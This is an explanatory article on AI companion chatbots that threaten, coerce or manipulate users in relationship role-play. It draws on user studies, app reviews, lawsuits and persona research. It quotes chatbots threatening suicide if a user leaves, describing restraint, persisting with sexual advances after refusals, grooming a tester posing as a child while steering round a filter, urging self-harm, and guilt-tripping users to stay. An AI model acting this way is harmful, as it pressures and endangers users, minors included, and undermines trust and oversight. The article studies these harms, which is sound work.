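# Threats and coercion by AI companions in relationship role-play

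## How a companion chatbot comes to speak as a character

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers its chatbot as a friend, partner or other character for a continuing relationship. The chatbots run on large language models, the same kind of software as ChatGPT, and people use them for company, romance or writing stories. Some companions have threatened users, threatened to harm themselves if the user left, and described holding the user by force.

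De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reproduced a mild case in an experiment. Participants chatted for fifteen minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and then sent a goodbye, such as "I'm going to head off now." For one group, the reply was "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" One participant wrote back, "Are you threatening me?" The researchers took the chatbot's line from replies they had collected from real companion apps.

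Nobody wrote the chatbot's line for that particular conversation on the real app, so one question is where it came from. Another is whether it was a move in a game the user had agreed to play or pressure on a person who wanted to leave. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since a line copied from a romance novel can still frighten the person who reads it.

### Companion apps and role-play

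The apps differ in who invents the character. Replika gives each user a single chatbot to customise, while Character.AI lets users write characters and publish them for strangers to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Many companion companies make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer.

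Some researchers use "companion" more broadly, for any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*). They have good reason to, because some people find romantic partners in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Six of the 16 young adults whom Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed about their romantic relationships with AI for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had done so. But the narrower meaning suits the question of threats better, because it picks out the companies that sell the relationship itself.

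Role-play is a conversation in which the user and the chatbot speak and act as characters. They usually put speech in quotation marks and actions between asterisks, as in Jessie's reply. People were improvising scenes together on LiveJournal, Reddit and Discord, and writing fan fiction, long before a language model could play one of the characters.

The narration habitually addresses the user as "you", which can mean either the user's character in the scene or the real person, and this ambiguity later causes a good deal of trouble. An in-story threat is made by one character to another within a scene the user has accepted. A threat aimed at the user affects the real person, for instance by resisting their wish to leave or by drawing on their real life. Jessie's reply is written like part of a scene, but the experimenters had not set one, and the reply answered a real goodbye.

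### How one reply gets made

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, given all the text before it. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a short word or part of a word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(reply | text so far) = P(token 1 | text so far) × P(token 2 | text so far, token 1) × …

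The developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web and books. At each position in the text, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. The calculation treats sincere statements and a villain's dialogue the same way, so fiction can begin to influence the model at this stage. If the text contains enough stories in which a jealous lover blocks the door, the model learns that such scenes tend to follow a goodbye. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to guess how much fan fiction and role-play a given model was trained on.

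After this stage, a model will continue any text, whether or not the result resembles a conversation, so the company trains it further on examples of the conversations it wants. MiniMax, the company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, has described how it does this for its role-play model, M2-her. It draws descriptions of a character and a user from a large library and has two models play the parts, while a planning module steers the plot and emotional tone. The system generates several versions and discards the weak ones. Another model periodically reviews the conversation and rewrites passages that have drifted, and each rewritten passage becomes the starting point for the next round.

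MiniMax deliberately adds more fiction at this stage by tuning some of the models that play characters on different styles of writing. It lists knowing when "to escalate conflict to drive the plot" among the skills of good storytelling, so it wants some conflict in the stories it sells.

The company then trains the model on preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. It turns people's reactions to replies into a score, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. MiniMax uses signals from its users' behaviour, including how long they stay and when they press "regenerate", the button that asks for a different reply. Choosing replies, or training a model to produce them, based on how long, how often or how much users chat is called engagement optimisation. The same score often combines what users want with how much they engage. Someone who stays another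 twenty minutes may be enjoying the scene, or may be arguing with a character who won't let them leave.

A character card, the text that tells the model whom to play, turns a general role-play model into a particular character. On Character.AI, the writer must supply a name and a greeting, which becomes the character's opening message, and may add a tagline, a description and a longer definition. The character is public unless the writer chooses otherwise. The model receives the card simply as text. In a code example from MiniMax, for instance, the description is part of the same request as the user's message. The model then continues a text that begins with a description of, say, a cold and possessive crime boss.

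Users' wishes reach the chatbot most directly through the card, but they are the wishes of whoever wrote it, who may not be the person chatting. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a 21-year-old woman who had fallen for a user-made Character.AI character who seemed at first to be a gentleman. He came from a book she didn't know, in which he has a mental illness. Her case also shows that the card is a second way for fiction to shape a character, whether or not the model was trained on that book. The card records only what its writer hoped for, and Kieserman and colleagues point out that the chatbot may behave differently. The company can also add its own instructions to the same block of text, for example to be cautious, or to end every reply with a question to keep the chat going.

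The model also receives the conversation so far. On its own it retains nothing between replies, so the app resends the earlier messages each time, up to a length limit, and may add stored notes about the user. A scene that has turned dark therefore makes a dark reply more likely, and users can steer the scene to be darker or lighter. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, describes users editing a reply to restore a role and its boundaries, and repeatedly reminding characters of a history that the characters kept losing.

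People like it when a companion's memory does work. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees took it as a sign of real care when her companion brought up a detail she had mentioned days earlier. Memory also lets a jealous character bring up real people in the user's life. Another woman had told her companion about her boyfriend, and when she travelled to his city, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else.

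Finally, the software chooses one reply. It normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same goodbye may lead the same character to wish the user well one evening and take their arm to stop them leaving the next. Even if a possessive reply has only a 1% chance, a million goodbyes will produce about ten thousand of them. A company can also generate several candidates and have a second model pick the best. That model may favour good prose or whatever keeps people in the chat. A safety filter may reject the reply. Users can also press "regenerate" to replace a reply, which MiniMax reports they do mostly at turning points in the plot, such as a confession of love.

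### Three explanations

Jessie's line could have entered at almost any of these points, and the usual explanations of companions' threats differ over which point matters most. The fiction explanation is that models learned to threaten from characters in stories and role-play text. The demand explanation is that users and character writers ask for, write or reward characters who threaten. The engagement explanation is that companions threaten because companies design or train them to keep users talking.

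Knox and colleagues' list of possible causes of harmful traits in AI companions includes training data that expresses the trait, design that serves what users want in the moment, and objectives and commercial incentives that favour engagement. They offer these as hypotheses for others to test. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same chatbot sentence.

### Threats, coercive language and manipulation

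A threat is a statement that the speaker will cause or allow harm to the user, itself or someone else, often unless the user complies. For example, when the 21-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study tried to end the relationship, her companion told her it would kill itself if she left.

Coercive language includes threats, but it can also pressure the user through described force, penalties, or control over whom they see and what they do. When the same companion heard that the user was going to a party in a dress, it told her, "Change your clothes." This was not a threat, because the companion announced no harm, but it was coercive because it ordered her to change what she was wearing. Jessie's grab at the arm is also coercive, because it is described force.

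Manipulation uses guilt, curiosity or deception rather than open threats or commands. De Freitas and colleagues tested a clear example on another group of participants: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Such a plea is close to a threat, and becomes one once the character says what it will do to itself if the user leaves.

Published studies draw these lines in different places, which affects their counts. De Freitas and colleagues use "emotional manipulation" for six tactics that apps use when a user says goodbye. These range from complaints that the user is leaving too soon, through hints of something worth staying for, to physical restraint. Most of what they count is much milder than a threat. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for companions, defines coercive control broadly enough to include any reply that pressures users to continue "against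 their stated wish to stop", which would cover an insistent enough guilt trip.

### How many people use companions

Survey estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for companionship range from 4% to 27%, and much of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The low figure is from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of people under 30 and 1% of those 65 and over used them for companionship.

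The 27% comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University in May. It is a share of adult internet users and includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for purposes as light as amusement. Within that group, 9% had used one for romantic chat and 8% had used Character.AI, or a little over 2% of adult internet users in each case. Another 17% of the group reported role-play, but the question asked about "various scenarios I might face", which seems to describe practice for events such as job interviews more than romantic role-play.

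Among young adults, romance may be much more common than that. Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 10% to 15% of those with a human partner also had an ongoing AI romantic companion, and another 20% to 30% had tried one. The sample was 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, according to Utah Policy's news summary, *Secret Soulmates*. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's 7% for companionship of every kind in nearly the same age group. Perhaps some people who flirt with a chatbot wouldn't call it companionship.

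Most use of general-purpose assistants does not involve companionship or role-play. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

The figures for minors are higher but less precise. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, estimated in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and that 52% did so at least a few times a month. About one in three used them for role-play, romance, friendship, emotional support or conversation practice, according to The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025). The organisation's newer survey covered 1,211 children and teenagers aged 9 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*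 (2026) reports that 65% of them had used AI in their free time, including nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds. That count combines ChatGPT with companion apps, so companion use can be no higher and is probably much lower.

The best recent figure from outside the United States comes from Gallup, which found that 33% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would ban users under 18, but surveys that group companion apps with ChatGPT can't show how many of those users left.

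## What companion chatbots have been recorded saying, and how often

So many people talk to companion chatbots that even rare behaviour gets recorded. The records include users' screenshots and angry reviews, researchers' interviews with users, excerpts in court filings, and occasional tests by journalists or child-safety groups. Screenshots show the chatbot's words but usually not what led up to them. Interviews provide that history but rely on users' memories, and court filings contain excerpts that one side selected for its case.

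The largest collection concerns Replika. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded six years of posts, ending in March 2023, from r/replika, a Reddit forum for the app's users. Software extracted the text from screenshots and identified the speakers by their side of the screen. That left 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. Two of the researchers developed 13 categories of harmful behaviour while labelling 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the rest. The study counted 10,371 excerpts as harmful, but it defined harm broadly. The largest category is misinformation, and one example is Replika telling a user that the French Open is a golf tournament.

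In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) of Drexel University collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed the very short and very long reviews, kept the 35,105 with a negative tone, and used GPT-3.5 to pick out complaints of sexual harassment. They then read all 1,040 reviews it flagged and removed 240 false positives, which left 800.

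Both collections end in 2023, and most of the software they describe is older. Namvarpour and colleagues report that in August 2021 Replika was running on a modified version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Chen and Hiniker's interviews are much more recent and cover about a dozen products. Their 16 participants came from seven countries, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts they had chosen themselves. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had already posted about their companions, so unusual experiences may be over-represented.

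### Violence and restraint

Zhang and colleagues classified 825 excerpts as physical aggression. In some of them, Replika describes cutting, choking, slapping or shooting the user or a third character. The category also includes approval of real violence. When one user asked whether it was all right to hit their brother with a belt, Replika answered that it was fine with it. The count therefore includes violence that was not directed at the user. It also excludes at least one scene of aggression against a user, in which Replika grabbed them by the hair and kissed them, because the researchers classified it as sexual misconduct.

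Most of the aggression arose in role-play, where Replika and the user often carried out the violence together. Some users sought it out through a popular forum challenge, in which they handed Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. It sometimes killed someone in the role-play. Screenshots from the challenge show what Replika could produce when prompted this way, but they are weak evidence of how it treated users who wanted an ordinary chat.

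Other users plainly hadn't asked for violence. One, who had begun the role-play, typed "\*falls to the ground\*", perhaps as a joke or a bid for sympathy. Replika replied by shooting the user's character in the head, then described sexual violence against the body. The user answered, "What???!!!!"

The app reviews also include threats of restraint. One reviewer told Replika that they were in a real-life relationship, and it said it would tie them up and have its way with them. This meets the strict definition of a threat because the chatbot announced a future harm. The reviewer didn't say whether they were role-playing at the time, but they had mentioned the relationship as a reason for Replika to stop.

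### Threats of self-harm

The 21-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study received the plainest threat in any of these studies when she tried to leave her Character.AI companion. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book. The relationship had lasted between three and six months. When it was going better, the companion had taken her to a playground in the story, told her she was the most important person in its life and more or less proposed.

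One user's companion began calling her an idiot and telling her she was overreacting. When she could no longer stand its possessiveness and wanted to break up, it replied, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew the companion wasn't a real person, but the threat still scared her a lot because suicide is a serious subject. She told researchers that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

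Her case is strong evidence that the threat affected her as well as the character she was playing, but weaker evidence about where the threat came from. The quotation comes from her own account, and Chen and Hiniker don't say whether the exchange was among the excerpts she shared. They also don't name the book, so readers can't check whether its character makes the same threat.

Nobody has counted threats like this one. Zhang and colleagues put 304 excerpts in a category for self-harm and suicide, but it mostly covers chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves or made light of self-harm. They also found scenes in which Replika claimed to have poisoned or shot itself, which disturbed users. They don't report whether those users had been trying to leave.

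Milder appeals of the same kind are easier to find, and not only in companion apps. A 24-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study, whose partner was ChatGPT, told it he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It said his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. A 20-year-old woman who used the Chinese app Maoxiang told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did or was only using it. Both users ended up looking after the chatbot's feelings, but neither chatbot threatened harm, so these are cases of manipulation rather than threats.

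### Jealousy, orders and penalties

Zhang and colleagues found 639 excerpts showing what they call "control", in which chatbots coerce users or assert dominance over them. They would probably have included the 21-year-old's companion ordering her to change out of a dress, though their own examples are much milder. When asked whether the user should leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. In another excerpt, it promised to do anything to make the user stay.

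Jealousy is counted under manipulation instead if Replika used it to make a user feel guilty about their human relationships. That category has 365 excerpts, but it also includes attempts to sell virtual outfits and subscriptions, so adding the two categories together would not give a count of possessive behaviour.

Chen and Hiniker's interviewee who got jealous notifications while visiting her boyfriend's city was also a 21-year-old Character.AI user. She had already changed how she described her life to keep her companion calm. When she mentioned her boyfriend, it asked why she had another man, so she started calling him "my boy best friend", and it responded a little better. One of the later notifications read, "I could be better." Her account doesn't establish whether the app had access to her location or was only using what she had told it.

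She described the messages as masculine and protective and wasn't a big fan of them, but she hadn't ended the relationship. She is one of the three participants who shared no chat excerpts, so the wording comes from her memory. The case is notable because the jealous messages reached her as notifications while she was busy with something else, rather than in a chat she had opened, perhaps wanting a story.

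Jealousy can also annoy the user when it stays inside the story. The woman on Maoxiang set up a classroom scene with her companion as the professor and herself as a student. While she tried to follow the lecture, the companion kept bringing up the invented male student in the next seat, and she repeatedly had to deny being unfaithful. Another woman's companion, on an app called BIMOBIMO, would block her when they argued, and she then had to win it back. The block counts as coercive language because it is a penalty, although the companion made no threat.

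### Advances that continue after "stop"

Unwanted sexual advances are the most common complaint. Zhang and colleagues found 1,678 excerpts of sexual misconduct, twice as many as for physical aggression. The category requires a sign that the user objected, such as an explicit refusal, but it also includes any sexual conversation involving someone underage and any encouragement of unethical sexual practices.

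Namvarpour and colleagues sorted their 800 reviews by what had happened. In 177 of them, or 22%, the chatbot persisted after the user had objected. Another 85 reviewers said the advances continued after they had used Replika's own controls, by voting its messages down, typing "stop" or choosing a non-romantic relationship in the settings. One had picked the "brother" option to prevent them. Some users who had paid for a romantic partner also complained, because Replika assaulted their character in role-play. The reviews are often brief, and 317 gave too little detail for the researchers to tell what had happened.

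Only 23 reviews were mainly about role-play, which seems inconsistent with the Reddit screenshots, where aggression usually occurred during role-play. The difference may come from who was writing. People who post screenshots in a fan forum often enjoy role-play and understand its conventions, while a reviewer who wanted a friendly chatbot may not have realised that the text between asterisks was part of a scene.

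Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants had the same kind of experience. The 21-year-old whose companion later threatened suicide was describing a dinner they were making together when it began telling her it couldn't control itself. She told it to stop and to shut up. It apologised, then started again. The woman on Maoxiang complained to her companion that it steered every subject towards sex, and it answered that this was part of its nature. Perhaps companions resume their advances after apologising because the software receives the whole conversation again before each reply, including the earlier advances.

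During role-play, some users say "stop" in character without meaning it. In most of these records there is little doubt that the user meant it, because they also complained to the developers, other users or a researcher.

The advances also became more or less common as Replika changed. Namvarpour and colleagues tracked harassment complaints as a share of each month's reviews, which rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. The share peaked at 2.97% in December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Early in 2023, after critical press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection agency, the company restricted sexual features, and complaints fell steeply. In 93 reviews, users described a chatbot that opened with romance or sex and then offered them a paid subscription to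 continue.

Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, and some reported that sexual role-play continued after they gave their age. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) about Character.AI relies partly on an April 2025 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, which it cites for the claim that chatbots made unwanted sexual remarks and engaged in sexual role-play. According to Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the company's bankruptcy papers include an outside test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and a character who gave his age as 21 entered into a sexual exchange. When the app's filter blocked a message, the character tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat, although the conversation was already private. This was grooming rather than a threat, and the test was a single conversation that the researcher set up.

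### Insults and encouragement to self-harm

Zhang and colleagues found 658 excerpts of verbal abuse by Replika, a chatbot meant to be a supportive friend. When one user asked what it had learned about them, Replika replied, "You're a failure." It swore at another user who gave one of its messages a thumbs-down during a role-play. As with aggression, the category includes abuse of other people, so Replika insulted fewer than 658 users, though the exact number is unknown.

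The most recent allegations, which are much worse, come from Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI. The state sued in January 2026 with many details blacked out, and its attorney general filed an unredacted version on 7 October. Horwitz (2026) described its examples in the Reuters article *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. One chatbot allegedly called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale" and recommended starvation for weight loss. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking of cutting themselves. The filing also quotes a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

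The conversations date from 2025, but the details became public in late 2026. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children. The circumstances of the chats are unclear, as Horwitz notes, so we can't tell whether any of the chatbots was playing a partner or, for example, a bully the user had chosen to argue with. Advice on self-harm would be no safer coming from a bully, but the role would affect what the case shows about companions in relationships.

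In 2024, after 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida died by suicide, his mother filed a lawsuit centered on relationship role-play with chatbots. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit alleged that chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Character.AI and Google settled the suit in January 2026. This summary describes alleged encouragement and does not indicate that a chatbot threatened him.

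A second family sued in Texas in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) reports the allegation that Character.AI chatbots encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested he could kill his parents for limiting his screen time. If this is accurate, a chatbot suggested violence against real people outside the role-play. Michigan Public's report on the case (2024) includes two chat excerpts supplied by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that sues technology companies. Lawyers tend to choose the worst passages, so even if the excerpts are authentic, a reader would need the preceding messages to judge who steered the conversation there.

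In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, the journalist Oberoi (2026) chatted with Character.AI in October 2026 and couldn't reproduce any of the behaviour described in the Kentucky filing. By then the company had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis, and these changes may have worked. But a few conversations without the behaviour are weak evidence that it has stopped. If a chatbot produced such a reply in one conversation out of a thousand, a tester who tried twenty conversations would have a 98% chance of never seeing it.

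### Claims to be watching

Some companions claim to see their users. One reviewer in the Drexel study reported that Replika claimed to have recorded a video of them during the chat and planned to send it later. Another felt that it was looking through the camera. A third asked why it insisted on having a photo and was told that it needed to "check" their location. The first report comes close to describing blackmail, although the review mentions no demand.

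Namvarpour and colleagues think the claims were probably hallucinations, false statements that a language model produces because they fit the text so far. A possessive or mysterious character might well claim to be watching. But users have no easy way to check, and they know the app on their phone does collect personal information. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, users were alarmed when Replika seemed to know nicknames, clothes or daily routines they had never mentioned. The collection's privacy violations category has 424 excerpts, including stories that don't involve the user, such as Replika saying it had once hidden a camera in somebody's house.

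### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues separated the chatbot's contribution from the user's by asking who had begun the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part in it or only encouraged it. The combinations give four roles for the chatbot.

- As a **perpetrator**, the chatbot begins the harmful behaviour and carries it out, as when it insults a user without provocation.
- As an **instigator**, it begins the behaviour and draws the user in. In one scene Replika arrived with beer and cocaine.
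- As a **facilitator**, it joins in or helps with something that the user began. A user lit a joint in a story, and Replika passed it back and forth.
- As an **enabler**, it approves of what the user began or lets it pass. Replika responded to one user's suicidal remark with enthusiasm.

The companion that threatened suicide at the break-up was a perpetrator, since the woman had done nothing harmful by wanting to leave. A companion is a facilitator when it plays out a kidnapping scene that the user asked for. The distinction matters for the demand explanation, because if most threats came from facilitators, users would have started most of them. Zhang and colleagues give examples of each role but don't report how many excerpts fell under each.

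Counting how often chatbots play each role would be difficult, because a role depends on who acted first and a screenshot begins wherever the user cropped it. In one exchange where the user is shot and falls to the ground, Zhang and colleagues class the chatbot as a perpetrator. That seems right for the lines they print, but an earlier message might have set up a gunfight. The scheme also has no role for the person who wrote the chatbot's character description. This hardly matters on Replika, but on Character.AI a stranger may have written the jealous husband whom the user meets, in which case neither the user nor the chatbot started the behavior.

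### From counts to rates

Zhang and colleagues report each type of harm as a share of harmful instances, not of all conversations. Control, for example, makes up 6.2% of harmful instances. The table below divides the same counts by all 35,390 excerpts.

| Category in Zhang and colleagues | Excerpts | Share of harmful instances | Share of all posted excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
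| Physical aggression | 825 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 304 | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Even the figures in the last column may be too high. When the two researchers labelled a random 2,000 excerpts by hand, they found harm in 454, or 22.7%. The figure for the whole collection, most of which GPT-4o labelled alone, is 29.3%. At the researchers' rate, the collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of 10,371. GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but it seems to have labelled excerpts as harmful more often than they did.

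The larger problem is that users chose what to post. Replika had more than 10 million users by 2023, and the 10,149 in the collection are about 0.1% of them. If users were ten times as likely to post a controlling exchange as an ordinary one, because it was shocking or funny, the 1.8% among posted excerpts would correspond to about 0.18% of all exchanges. If embarrassment made them half as likely to post one, the true figure would be about 3.5%. Both guesses are plausible, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of almost twenty.

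The app reviews have the same weakness. The 800 complaints are 2.3% of the negative reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues searched, and 0.5% of all the reviews they collected. But someone may write one review after a year of daily chats or after five minutes, and most users never write any. All 800 complaints are about sexual harassment, so a reviewer whose companion had only threatened to kill itself wouldn't be counted.

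Chen and Hiniker report one suicide threat among 16 people, and they don't offer it as a rate. Even if the 16 were a random sample of people with AI partners, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%. Lawsuits don't provide a rate either. According to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), the attorney general puts the number of Kentuckians who use Character.AI in the tens of thousands, but lawyers selected the handful of chats in the complaint, so dividing one number by the other would not show how often such chats occur.

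The audit of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues gives a rate, but only for replies to a goodbye. None of these sources shows how often a companion threatens its user in ordinary conversation, whether per message, per conversation or per person. Estimating that would require a random sample of chats, each complete enough to show whether the user had asked for the scene. The companies store those chats, but only one of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed volunteered an entire history.

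## The case that models learned the threats from fiction

Many of the recorded lines would fit easily into a romance novel or a thriller, such as when a partner grabs an arm at the door, asks who the other man is, or threatens suicide at a break-up. This resemblance is the main clue supporting the fiction explanation. When a user tries to leave a possessive character, the conversation looks like scenes in romance, fan fiction and thrillers where jealous lovers make threats. A threat then becomes a likely next line, even if the company didn't design it and the user didn't want it.

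The content of the threats also fits this explanation. A chatbot can't grab anyone or end its own life, so threats to do either only make sense coming from a human character.

### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a model playing a part. The argument rests on this account, which was written partly to discourage people from treating chatbots as human. An opening description, such as a character card, only begins to define the part. As the conversation grows, it adds to that description or overrides it, so a user can move the chatbot into a different role without meaning to.

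The roles come from the training text, which includes novels, screenplays and biographies. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot given a suitable lead-in starts to play the rejected lover, because the love triangle is such a familiar plot. The paper was written soon after Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users reported that it threatened them with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them, although Microsoft was offering it as a search tool.

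A model doesn't settle on one part in advance, as a human actor does. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot never picks an object, as a person would, but only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object. In the same way, a companion's early messages are consistent with many characters, including a kind partner and a partner who is kind until someone crosses him. Shanahan and colleagues call this range of possible characters a superposition.

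Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before companies train them on people's preferences. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended the account to finished products. They argue that a model learns many characters from its first training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Part of their evidence is behaviour that nobody would have trained for, such as when a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the account covers.

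### One goodbye, two characters

Suppose a user tells a companion that they are tired and going to bed. The numbers that follow are hypothetical. Assume that the character can turn out to be one of two kinds: a sincerely gentle partner, who answers a goodbye with a threat 0.01% of the time, or a possessive one, who does so 10% of the time. Then

P(threat) = P(gentle) × 0.0001 + P(possessive) × 0.10

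A character card for a kind and patient partner makes it unlikely that the character will turn out to be possessive, but doesn't rule it out, since plenty of fictional partners seem kind at first. The probability might be 2%, as an illustration. A card for a possessive crime boss might raise it to 90%, but not to 100%, because some fictional crime bosses turn out to be gentle.

| Text before the goodbye | Chance the character is possessive | Chance of a threat |
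|---|---|---|
| Gentle card | 2% | 0.21% |
| Gentle card, then one jealous remark | 29% | 2.9% |
| Possessive card | 90% | 9.0% |

The middle row shows how a conversation can change the character. If a possessive partner is twenty times as likely as a gentle one to ask "Who were you with?", asking it once raises the odds that the character is possessive from 2:98 to 40:98, or from 2% to 29%. The threat becomes about fourteen times as likely, although the card hasn't changed.

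The possessive card is about 43 times as likely as the gentle one to produce a threat. But if users said goodbye to gentle characters 50 times as often as to possessive ones, the gentle characters would produce slightly more threats in total. This is one way the account could explain threats from companions that nobody designed to be menacing.

### Characters inside the model

The sum above describes how a model behaves, and Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether anything inside the model corresponds to a character. Researchers have since looked for such a correspondence in models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes each token. Averaging the activations while a model plays a character gives a kind of fingerprint of that character.

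Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, made such averages for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five versions of the instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model checked the answers, and the researchers dropped those that didn't play the part. They then calculated

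Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the roles

The result is a direction, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual assistant manner. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are close to the Assistant, while bard and ghost are far from it. On a closely related measure in Gemma, "romantic" was one of the five roles farthest from the Assistant.

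A similar direction exists before a company trains the model to be an assistant. When the researchers pushed the raw versions of Gemma and Llama along it towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants. So the characters that later training uses already come from the first training text, as the role-play account predicts. But that text includes real consultants as well as fictional ones, so the result doesn't show how much fiction contributed.

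Other studies have found directions for particular traits. According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* (2025) identified a direction for "evil" and broke it down into smaller components, including psychological manipulation and insults. Those components also activate on examples of the same behaviour in the training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found a "toxic persona" component in GPT-4o. It activated most strongly on training documents that quoted morally questionable characters, and artificially increasing it made the model misbehave. This links a chatbot's bad conduct to the dialogue of bad characters, though not to jealous lovers in particular.

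However, a misbehaving model may not be playing a recognisable villain. After training on insecure computer code, some models start saying they want to harm humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether such models had become toxic characters. It had the original models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight such characters, including a vengeful prison guard. None of the eight matched the answers of the models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample of fiction's villains, but the result counts against explaining every hostile reply as a role learned from fiction.

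### Drift in emotional conversations

Lu and colleagues also tracked how models move along the axis during a conversation. Other AI models played the users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant. All three models moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether an AI is conscious. Disclosures of emotional vulnerability were among the messages that preceded the largest departures.

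Users of romantic companions send a lot of messages like that. The models in the experiment also began as ordinary assistants with no special instructions, whereas a companion starts with a character card containing instructions to play someone else.

Moving away from the Assistant doesn't by itself make a model cruel. In a separate test, models gave more harmful answers the further they had moved, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

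"Drift" also suggests a slow slide, which the data only partly support. A model's position depended most on the user's latest message. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information, and a series of practical questions brought it back towards its assistant manner. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time. Someone who talks to a companion only about feelings would seldom send messages that bring it back in this way.

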